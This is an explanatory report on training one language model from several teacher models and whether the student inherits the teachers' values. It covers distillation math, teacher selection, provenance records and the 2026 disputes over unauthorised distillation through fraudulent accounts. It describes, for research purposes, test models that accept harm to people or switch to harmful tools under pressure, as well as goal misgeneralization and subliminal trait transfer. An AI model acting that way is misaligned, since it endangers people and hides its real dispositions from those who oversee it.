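# Training one AI model on data from several teachers, and whether it takes on their values as well as their skills

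## What it means to train one student on several teachers

Developers of AI language models often train a new model, called the student, on answers from people or other AI models, called teachers. Suppose a developer wants a model that solves mathematics problems like one teacher, writes like a second and refuses dangerous requests like a third. She collects worked solutions from the first, essays from the second and refusals from the third, then trains a single student on the mixture. The student will probably improve at all three tasks. It may also pick up traits she didn't intend to teach, such as the mathematics teacher's tendency to put profit ahead of someone's safety, even though none of the solutions mentions profit or safety. Testing whether the student learned mathematics won't show whether it picked up such traits, or how mixing the teachers affected them.

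### The terms

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("unhappy" might split into "un" and "happy"). Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these are called its output probabilities. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 0.97 and spread the other 0.03 over thousands of alternatives.

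A teacher can supply a demonstration, which is the task done in full, such as a worked solution to an equation. It can also supply a label, which is a verdict on something that already exists, such as "this answer is wrong" or "reply B is better than reply A". A hard label gives only the verdict, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for every possible verdict. Soft labels carry more information because a student can learn something about how the teacher generalises from the relative probabilities of the wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier shown a picture of a BMW. The classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot".

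Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given example answers. If the example is "12 × 12 = 144", each training step makes "144" a little more probable after "12 × 12 =". Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or its output probabilities. Distillation on text is SFT on examples the teacher wrote, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on reasoning text from its large model R1. Distillation on text works even when the teacher is a closed commercial model, but matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals (Hugging Face, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, 2026).

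To match probabilities a developer also needs a number for how far apart two sets of them are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, and sum over the possible next tokens x:

forward KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward KL averages over what the teacher writes, and reverse KL averages over what the student writes. If a teacher opens half its letters with "Dear" and half with "Hello", and a student uses "Dear" 99% of the time and "Hello" 1%, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64, using natural logarithms. The forward KL is higher because it gives heavy weight to the student almost never using an opening that the teacher uses often. In a second example, the teacher uses "Dear" in 50% of its letters, "Hello" in 49.9% and "Yo"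 in 0.1%, while the student uses "Yo" in 10% and each of the others in 45%. Here the forward KL is 0.10 and the reverse KL is 0.37, because reverse KL is high mainly when a student often writes something its teacher would hardly ever write.

### Where distillation came from

The method began with many teachers. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, observed that the best predictors were then often ensembles, hundreds or thousands of models that vote together, and that these were too big and slow for a search engine or a hearing aid. They compressed the ensemble into one small model. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, trace the idea back to work from 1996 that fitted a single decision tree to the predictions of many. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation. They trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in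 their random starting weights, averaged the predictions, and trained one network of the same size on the averages. A single network trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the ensemble 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%, so the distilled network kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain.

Those ten networks had the same design, data and task, and nobody had reason to ask what they were disposed to do. Averaging them cancelled random errors from training, but it would not cancel a systematic error they all shared. Yamamoto and Wainwright proved, for one family of statistical models, that a student which simply matches a biased teacher keeps a prediction error above a fixed floor no matter how much data it sees. Their result concerns one teacher and wrong predictions rather than values, but it shows that more data from the same teacher will not always remove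 a bias.

### Three kinds of pool

"Several teachers" can mean three arrangements, and evidence from one does not carry over automatically to the others.

The oldest form of multi-teacher training uses a crowd of people who write demonstrations or label answers. They supply text and judgments but no token probabilities, and they disagree both because they hold different opinions and because they make mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two demographic groups gave different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each "teacher" is a group's majority view, so the training data leave out disagreement within the group.

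A pool can also consist of independent AI models, such as models from different companies. They may have different vocabularies and different base models (the general models from which developers start further training), and they often provide only text. Clean experiments on such pools are hard to find. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) used two models from separate companies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, purely as text generators, but it evaluated each teacher separately, so its results are evidence about single teachers rather than a pool.

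The third arrangement has become common in the largest models of 2026. A developer makes several copies of one base model, trains each copy further in one domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then distils these specialist teachers into a single student. According to Hugging Face, developers do this because when one model goes through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in domain after domain, the skills from one stage tend to decay in the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then merging them by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teachers score each token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues built 61 image-recognition specialists from one generalist network, but they had not yet shown that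 they could distil the specialists back into it.

The specialists usually match the student in size and share its lineage, the chain of base models and teachers from which a model descends. If their common base has an unwelcome tendency, every specialist starts out with it, and adding another specialist won't dilute it unless that specialist's training removed it. Experimenters have also seen subliminal learning most reliably when teacher and student share a lineage. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait.

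### Why values are a separate question

A developer can test a skill such as mathematics by holding back some problems, marking the student's solutions against an answer key and comparing the score with the teacher's. There is no comparable answer key for a disposition, which in this report means a stable tendency in how a model acts, measured on situations outside its training data. A value here means a disposition that shows in choices where aims conflict. For example, a model that puts profit first and a model that puts safety first make the same choice when the profitable option is also the safe one, so that choice doesn't show which value a model has.

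Models with nearly the same skills can have very different values. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of the model Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people for the sake of its task and another to avoid it. The copies scored 74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In a test of harm avoidance, the first copy declined actions that served its task but risked hurting people in 24.9% of scenarios, and the second did so in 56.3%. A developer who chose a mathematics teacher by knowledge and reasoning scores alone would have missed this difference.

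A model's behavior alone is not enough to infer its values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that different combinations of goals and competence can explain the same behavior. For example, a commuter who drives the long way to work every morning might want to arrive early but be hopeless with maps. Or she might read maps very well and like the coast road, or want to be late. All of these explanations predict the same route.

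In their formal version, a policy π is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A reward function R scores actions by how much the agent wants them. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. The pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward.

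Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out silly planners like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R), and found that the silly explanations are among the simplest. An agent that wants nothing and just does π has a very short description, and so does an agent that greedily maximises a reward of 1 for whatever it was going to do anyway. Simplicity also cannot separate a person's goals from their opposites, because if (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), an agent with the opposite goals that gets everything exactly backwards, and its description is longer by at most a pair of minus signs.

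I think these results have a fairly modest lesson for someone testing a language model. A claim about the model's values rests on an assumption about its competence, and the experimenter ought to state that assumption or test it. The first theorem assumes nothing about how rational the agent is, which nobody does in practice. The simplicity results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, and the further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones is a conjecture with qualitative support. People routinely attribute goals to each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people share "normative assumptions", prior beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observation alone.

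The theorem assumes that the observer sees the agent's behaviour in every possible situation. Developers see far less, which leaves them with a further ambiguity that more testing can resolve. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a second agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, and it went for the coin wherever the experimenters put it. On ordinary levels the two agents look alike, because both run right and get the coin. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls all the goals that fit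 the training behaviour the "training-compatible goal set", which here includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". Telling these two goals apart requires a level where they call for different actions, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a distinguishing level.

Language models show the same gap. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on synthetic documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. The explanation was a liking for affordable things in one copy's documents and a liking for American things in the other's. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese ("I prefer cream cheese over Brie"). The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions in politics. This is a toy case,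 and the researchers created the difference deliberately. But because the fine-tuning data were identical, they could not alone have determined which value each model learned from them.

The developer's third teacher is an example of this problem. Its refusals could come from a model that protects people or from one that avoids alarming words, and a student trained on them could learn to do either.

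### How experiments measure a value

Experimenters get around the problem by building situations where the candidate values lead to different actions. The most direct method is a forced choice. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in charge of an operation, such as a farm with a target for crop yield, and makes it choose between meeting the target, which will injure some of the workers, and missing the target to spare them. A parallel set of scenarios replaces the people with cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. This control is important because a model that avoids harming people may simply be avoiding damage of any kind. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people in 96% of scenarios, but it sacrificed the furniture for the goal in only 13% of the control cases. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 44% and 97%.

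Simhi and colleagues also asked the models which option was more harmful, and the answers agreed with human judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a reason to run this sort of check. The result makes it hard to explain a harmful choice by saying that the model had a good aim but failed to notice the harm, though other kinds of incompetence could still explain it. Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 21% of scenarios in Simhi and colleagues' test and in 51% in Tang and Yen's, so a harm-avoidance score means little unless it is compared with another score from the same set-up.

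Surveys offer a second measure. Liu and colleagues count how many of a model's answers match the majority answer of each of two groups, then divide the first count by the sum of both. If 60 answers match the Democratic majority and 40 match the Republican, the agreement score is 0.6. A score of 0.5 means no lean. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so skill doesn't affect the score. But a model gives up nothing by picking an option on a questionnaire, so this is a weaker test of a value than a choice that requires giving something up. The form of the question also matters, because a model can describe a group's opinions well without answering as that group would. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to the survey options with the percentages it states when asked how a group would answer, and finds that the stated percentages are closer to the real human distribution.

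The third measure, PropensityBench, tests actions. Tang and Yen used it on their students. It gives a model tools and a task, makes the legitimate route fail repeatedly under growing pressure, and records whether the model switches to a tool with harmful consequences. The same tool appears under two names, one that makes the harm obvious (force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access) and one that sounds routine (enable_direct_log_access_mode), while the description states the consequences either way. Tang and Yen found that the name alone changed behaviour substantially. Some of their students seldom called any tool, so a low rate of harmful calls can mean that a model avoids harm or just that it rarely acts.

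## Choosing the teachers and recording where the data came from

The developer who wants one student with three skills has to decide how many teachers to use, how strong they should be, how closely related to the student they can be, and which of their answers to keep. Researchers have mostly compared these options by measuring the student's skills after training. Those comparisons provide little evidence about values, but they influence which teachers developers use in practice, and so which values the student could pick up along with the skills.

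### How many teachers

The clearest evidence for using many teachers comes from models that don't write text. An embedding model turns an object, such as a molecule or a sentence, into a list of numbers that other programs can use to make predictions about it. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation*, Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2025) trained a student to embed molecules using eight teachers, some of which read a molecule as a string of letters, some as a graph of atoms and bonds, and some as a three-dimensional shape. They compared it with students trained on just one or two of the best-performing teachers, testing them all on predicting properties that matter for drugs, such as absorption and toxicity. The student with eight teachers did consistently better, except at predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier, where all the scores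 were close. Each extra teacher made a training step less than 1% longer.

So adding weaker teachers to strong ones helped here, and the training method probably explains why they did so little damage. Write S(X) for the student's embedding of an object and T_k(X) for the embedding from teacher k, out of K teachers. Training minimises

(1/K) Σ h(T_k(X) | S(X))

where h, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the teacher's embedding remains once the student's is known. The student doesn't have to copy any of its teachers. It only has to keep enough information for a small add-on to predict what each of them produced, and the researchers throw the add-ons away after training. Adding a weak teacher means keeping some extra information, which later programs can ignore. A language model has to write something, so a weak teacher's habits can come out in its answers.

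For language models, the number of data sources can also be mistaken for the number of teachers. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a large study of how to build training data for reasoning, varied the number of sources its programming questions came from, but used one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, to answer them all. Students trained on questions from the two best sources averaged 41.3 on a set of tests, and students trained on questions from sixteen sources averaged 36.4. This result doesn't show whether using more teachers lowers scores.

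Teachers can also be less independent than they look. *More Than One Teacher* (2025) compares four small teachers, all reasoning models, with a single large one, DeepSeek-R1. One of the four is a Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. Another, built to reproduce R1's early abilities, started from the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model. Because these two teachers started from nearly the same model and were both developed with R1 as the example, a trait they share is not independent evidence from two sources.

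### How strong the teachers should be

As part of more than 1,000 controlled experiments, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested whether the model with the best test scores makes the best teacher. For each option, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. To compare teachers, they used each of three models as the only teacher.

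| Teacher | Student's average after programming data | Its programming score | Student's average after mathematics data | Its mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 0.5 | 30.6 | 49.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 was itself the stronger model, beating QwQ-32B by 9% on a programming test and by 8% and 23% on two science tests. Yet students trained on its data scored lower on average than those trained on QwQ-32B's, by 1.9 and 2.6 points, with standard errors of about half a point. They did better in some areas. The student trained on R1's mathematics data scored 14.9 on the programming tests, against 10.9 for the one trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics data. Which teacher is better therefore depends partly on what the developer wants the student to do.

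The gap in ability between teacher and student is one possible explanation, but it fits only the first two rows of the table. A small student may not be able to make good use of reasoning from a much more capable model, and R1 has more than twenty times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion, is the closest in size to the 7-billion-parameter student, and it was the worst teacher by a wide margin. Its student scored 0.5 on programming after programming data but 52.1 on mathematics, so the trouble may have been the way Phi-4 writes out its programming answers. The researchers also used the same sampling settings for all three teachers, which may have suited some better than others.

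A more recent paper, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), proposes a metric for how well a particular teacher fits a particular student. It uses a wider range of teachers, with five students from the Qwen and LLaMA families. The teachers differ in style as well as strength. The GPT-OSS models, for example, tend to reason concisely, while DeepSeek-R1 generally goes into more detail. Leaderboards don't show that kind of difference, so a small trial of each teacher on the developer's own student is probably worthwhile.

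*CoT-Evo* (2025), by contrast, compared teachers on biology and chemistry problems and found that the strongest, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model, generally produced better reasoning and more usable answers. Even so, only 37% of R1's biology answers and 35% of its chemistry answers passed the check. These figures describe the data each teacher produced, whereas Guha and colleagues measured what a student learned from equal amounts of data. A strong teacher could easily produce usable answers more often and still teach a student less per example.

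The molecule and reasoning results are compatible. Formont and colleagues added weaker teachers to strong ones, while Guha and colleagues replaced a strong teacher with a weaker one. Both results give the developer a reason not to drop a teacher just because it scores lower. Neither study measured values, so the developer can't use them to judge whether such a teacher is safe to include.

### How closely related they should be

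QwQ-32B and the student that learned so well from it are both Qwen models. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 therefore doesn't separate the effect of the quality of QwQ's answers from the effect of shared lineage, which might make those answers easier to learn. If shared lineage did help, the developer faces a trade-off, because it also seems to make subliminal learning more likely. Separate experiments test how far traits pass between different base models.

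Choosing teachers from different model families at least keeps them from all inheriting the same base model's faults. But a family name is a poor guide to which models a teacher was built from. The first of the four small models above, for example, has a Qwen base and a DeepSeek teacher.

The student model's earlier training also matters. *Which Reasoning Trajectories* used base models rather than chat models as students, partly to keep earlier instruction data from overlapping with the new reasoning data. A developer who starts from a chat model adds her teachers to those the model's makers already used.

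### Which answers to keep

For mathematics and programming problems, developers often sample several answers from the teacher and keep only the correct ones. They compare the final result of each mathematical answer with a known solution, and they run programs on test cases. An early OpenThoughts dataset of 114,000 examples used both checks on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

The benefit of filtering is less clear. For the third version of their dataset, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained students on 31,600 of the answers that passed. In mathematics, students averaged 41.6 with randomly chosen answers, 40.0 with answers verified by a GPT model, and 41.9 with all 63,200 answers. No filter in any subject did well enough to justify the lost data, so the researchers dropped the step. A stricter check might do better, because their filters included verification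 by a language model and agreement among several answers, which both make more mistakes than matching answers against a known solution.

Whatever it does for skill, a correctness filter can't be relied on to remove an unwelcome disposition. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 solutions, 600 of them correct, and in a tenth of them it recommends the cheapest option without considering who might get hurt. By Bayes' rule,

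P(habit | correct) = P(habit) × P(correct | habit) / P(correct)

If solutions with the habit are right as often as the others, the last two terms cancel, and about 60 of the 600 surviving solutions will have the habit, still a tenth. The filter reduces the habit's share only to the extent that solutions with the habit are wrong more often than the others. A filter that looks only at final answers would probably treat Tang and Yen's harm-accepting and harm-avoiding models alike.

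With several teachers, filtering for correct solutions can favour the wrong one. If a careful teacher and a reckless teacher each write 1,000 solutions, and 300 of the careful teacher's and 600 of the reckless teacher's are correct, the reckless teacher supplies two thirds of the filtered data. A developer who meant to use equal shares will notice the change only if she counts how many of each teacher's solutions remain.

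She could add a second filter for values by having people or a model read each answer for signs of bad judgement. That would catch the recommendation to buy the cheapest option, but it would miss a trait passed on through subliminal learning.

### Teachers that nobody chose

The developer often won't know who all her teachers are. People post chatbot answers on forums and websites without saying so, and someone she pays to write essays may ask a chatbot for a draft. If she trains on that text, the chatbot is one of her teachers, even if her records don't list it.

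Public datasets raise the same problem even when their makers are open about their methods. QwQ-32B wrote the answers in OpenThoughts3, but other models helped write or select the questions. The mathematics questions came from a collection generated by a language model. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of the programming questions, and only the hardest stayed in. GPT-4.1-mini answered the mathematics and science questions, and only those with the longest answers stayed in. The GPT models weren't strictly teachers, since the student didn't train on their answers, but they helped determine which questions it saw. Guha and colleagues published all of this, but someone who later merges the dataset with five others may keep only a label such as "mathematics, 850,000 examples".

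A teacher may itself have been trained on other models' answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by NDTV in November 2026 as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If another developer used the resulting model as a teacher, her student would have two OpenAI models in its lineage, and she couldn't tell this from the name "Qwen". An unrecorded source might also be poisoned.

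### The dispute over American models

The Shanghai researchers published what they did, but most of the argument in 2026 has been about companies that have not acknowledged using American models. The public evidence in those cases is much weaker.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attribution, based on internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and in some cases reports from industry partners. It didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Even if the account is accurate, it would still be unclear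 how much of the material went into any particular released model.

Two of Anthropic's claims concern values. It said DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such topics. If that is right, DeepSeek was using Claude to instil a disposition that Anthropic hadn't intended. Anthropic also said that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is a prediction about which dispositions a student takes on, and the announcement includes no test of it.

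OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract the private reasoning its models write before they answer. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", its term for systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The company told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

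OpenAI also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In July, Moonshot had denied that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Independent researchers have since found that Kimi K3's output on certain prompts is strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express reported their caution that the work "cannot causally establish distillation".

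China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic also calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and says leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defended it as an important part of how open-source AI works, and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The disagreement is therefore mainly about permission, fake accounts and scale.

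People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters reviewed show that Chinese researchers and companies have trained models on the output of American models, but not how much this helped.

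A student model can pick up a teacher's traits just as easily whether or not its developer had permission to use that teacher's data. But if the developer hides which teachers she used, people who later build on her model won't know to test for those teachers' traits.

### What a provenance record should hold

A provenance record states where each part of the training data came from. *Stepwise-Querying* makes a careful start by recording the version of each teacher queried, the dates of the queries, the reasoning settings and the sampling configuration. Dates and versions matter because a teacher can change while the data is being collected. According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A dataset gathered that way and labelled only "Claude" would mix data from two teachers.

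For a pool, the record needs more than that. For each batch of data it should hold:

- the teacher's identity, meaning the exact model and version, or for people an anonymous identifier and the instructions they received
- the date, the full prompt, and the reasoning and sampling settings
- the teacher's lineage as far as anyone knows it, including its base model and its own teachers
- what the teacher supplied, such as a demonstration, a label, a translation or a score
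- the origin of the questions, and any model that wrote, rated or selected them
- the filtering rule, with the number of answers sampled and kept for each teacher
- the licence or terms that covered the data
- for data from elsewhere, its source and version, and whether its makers checked for model-written text
- results from any tests of the teacher's dispositions, with the test set-up

Many of these entries will have to be "unknown", especially for web text. The developer should write "unknown" rather than leave the entry blank, so that later testers know the student may have had a teacher nobody listed.

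## Training on pooled answers and labels

A developer can combine the teachers' outputs in several ways, and the same teachers can produce very different students depending on which she picks. She can shuffle all their answers together and fine-tune the student on the full set. If she can read the teachers' output probabilities, she can average those instead. Or she can have the teachers vote and train the student on the winning answers.

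### What a student learns from a shuffled pool

Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(y|x) over the training examples, where q(y|x) is the probability the student gives to answer y after prompt x. Suppose teacher k supplies a share α_k of the data, a fraction d_k(x) of its prompts are x, and it answers x with y with probability p_k(y|x). The cross-entropy is then

L = −Σ_x Σ_k α_k d_k(x) Σ_y p_k(y|x) log q(y|x)

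Now take a single prompt. Teacher k's share of the data on that prompt is

w_k(x) = α_k d_k(x) / Σ_j α_j d_j(x)

and the pooled answers to it follow the distribution

p\*(y|x) = Σ_k w_k(x) p_k(y|x)

Each prompt x contributes −Σ_y p\*(y|x) log q(y|x) to the loss, weighted by how common the prompt is, where q is the student's distribution and p\* is the weighted average of its teachers' distributions. This sum equals the entropy of p\*, which the student can't change, plus the forward KL divergence from p\* to q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when q = p\*, so training pushes the student towards that average.

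For example, suppose teachers A, B and C supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and each has the same proportion of prompts making a certain borderline request. A refuses the request with probability 0.9, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. The student should come to refuse with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53

The student refuses about half the time, unlike any of its teachers. Teacher A nearly always refuses, and the other two seldom do.

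Suppose instead that A's data contain no such request, perhaps because A only wrote mathematics solutions. A still supplies half of the dataset, but its weight on this request is zero. B's weight rises to 0.6 and C's to 0.4, and the refusal probability falls to 0.16. A developer who knows only each teacher's share of the whole dataset can't tell which of the two students she will get.

The pool also affects how the student refuses. A contributes 0.45 of the 0.53, so about 85% of the refusals in the data are A's. If A lectures the user whenever it refuses and the others don't, most of the student's refusals will include a lecture.

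The formula describes a student with enough data and capacity to fit the pool exactly. Real students rarely see the same prompt twice, so they generalise from similar prompts, and the training data don't specify which similarities matter. If A's data lack this request but include refusals of other requests, the student may apply A's caution here too and refuse more than 16% of the time. A teacher's habits can also stay confined to its own kind of prompt if those prompts are easy to recognise. If all of A's examples begin with the same instruction, the student can learn to act like A when it sees that instruction and like B and C when it doesn't, so a test without the instruction would miss A's habits.

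Yamamoto and Wainwright propose a different use for a teacher whose bias would make p\* wrong. The teacher learns to predict the student's errors on examples with known answers, and the student uses those predictions to correct itself instead of copying the teacher's answers. They prove that, in their family of statistical models, this removes the persistent error that copying leaves. The method requires known answers, which a developer may have for mathematics but won't have for most questions of value.

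### Averaging probabilities instead

If the teachers' probabilities are available, the developer can train the student directly on their average. For a single choice between refusing and complying, an ordinary weighted average gives the same target as the shuffled pool, 0.53, without the sampling noise. She can also get this target by computing a forward KL loss for each teacher and averaging the losses with the same weights.

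Formont and colleagues describe another version, averaging the teachers' logits, as a common method. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns its scores into probabilities. Because that conversion uses exponentials, averaging logits amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the refusal example:

refuse: 0.9^0.5 × 0.2^0.3 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.369

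comply: 0.1^0.5 × 0.8^0.3 × 0.9^0.2 = 0.290

refusal probability: 0.369 / (0.369 + 0.290) = 0.56

This is close to 0.53, but the two averages differ more when one teacher is almost certain. If C refused with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.51 and the geometric one 0.24. With a geometric mean, even a teacher with a small weight can greatly reduce the probability of a response by giving it a probability near zero.

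Voting has a more drastic effect. If each teacher votes for its more likely action, complying wins two to one, and a student trained on the winning action never refuses. If each teacher instead votes with one sampled answer, refusal wins about 25% of the time.

For longer answers, averaging the teachers' probabilities token by token also differs from shuffling their transcripts. Suppose one teacher always answers in French and another always in English. Every transcript stays in one language, so a student trained on transcripts learns to continue a French opening in French. Averaging requires both teachers to continue the same text, including text that only one of them would have started. If the English teacher would switch a French answer to English at the next sentence 30% of the time, an equal average trains the student to switch 15% of the time. The student could then mix languages within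 an answer, which neither teacher does in its own answers.

The extra information in probabilities can still help with skills. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACTD*, used three reasoning models to teach a much smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The student averaged 20.0% before training and 20.9% after fine-tuning on the three teachers' shuffled answers. The paper's own method, which computes a loss for each teacher from its probabilities and averages the losses, raised the score to 29.0%. The same method with one teacher reached 27.8%, so the extra teachers added only 1.2 points. With an older loss, the student did slightly worse with three teachers (24.1%) than with the best single one (24.5%).

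The comparison between 20.9% and 29.0% mixes the effect of using answers or probabilities with the effect of using different text. The shuffled pool contained text the teachers wrote, while the other method used the teachers' probabilities for solutions that came with the dataset. Fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions without a teacher gave 22.5%. The teachers were also less varied than they appear from their names, since all three came from DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 models.

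Zhang and colleagues' loss adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, instead of using the more common KL divergence. They chose it to improve mathematics scores and don't discuss that it could also change how often a student refuses. The number with the smallest average absolute distance from several others is their median, so when there are two possible tokens and the teachers are equally weighted, the student's target is the median of the teachers' probabilities. If three teachers give the token that begins a refusal probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the target is 0.2, while averaging would give 0.4. The student could therefore refuse half as often as it would with averaging.

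### Models with different vocabularies

Averaging probabilities requires the teachers' lists of tokens to match, and models from different companies usually have different lists. For example, Llama 3 models treat "201" as a single token, while Qwen3 models split it into "2", "0" and "1". Qwen3 models therefore have no single-token probability for "201" to average with Llama 3's.

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, introduced FuseLLM to get around this. They took three 7-billion-parameter models with different designs, Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, and had each one predict every next token in about a million documents. They matched tokens across vocabularies by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one spelling into another. Then they trained a copy of Llama-2 on a loss that weighted predicting the actual text at 0.9 and matching the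 combined predictions at 0.1.

The three models' predictions were combined in two ways. One method averaged them, giving more weight to the models that predicted the text better. The other used only the best predictor for each text, which amounts to setting w_k(x) to 1 for that teacher and 0 for the rest. Using only the best predictor scored slightly higher on all three groups of tests. On reasoning, it scored 41.75, against 41.04 for averaging. Llama-2 originally scored 39.70 on reasoning, and 40.44 after further training on the same documents without the other models.

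So fusion helped only slightly, and the student sometimes scored below its teachers. In programming it scored 15.56, better than Llama-2's 14.63 but worse than OpenLLaMA's 18.11 and MPT's 17.26. On a task about geometric shapes, Llama-2's score fell from 34.4 to 22.8 after fusion. Wan and colleagues suggest that the other two models, which both scored 0 on that task, may have caused the drop. But Llama-2's score fell even further, to 19.2, when it was trained on the documents alone, so the documents seem a more likely cause.

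The next version, described in *Knowledge Fusion of Chat LLMs* (2024), fused pairs of chat models into several students with the same structure and size. The shared structure lets developers merge the students' weights, which *FuseChat* (2024) notes is only possible for models with identical architectures. According to *Skill Weaving* (2026), FuseChat 2.0 used statistics to match tokens, and FuseChat 3.0 added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. DPO compares whole answers, so the teachers' vocabularies no longer have to match the student's.

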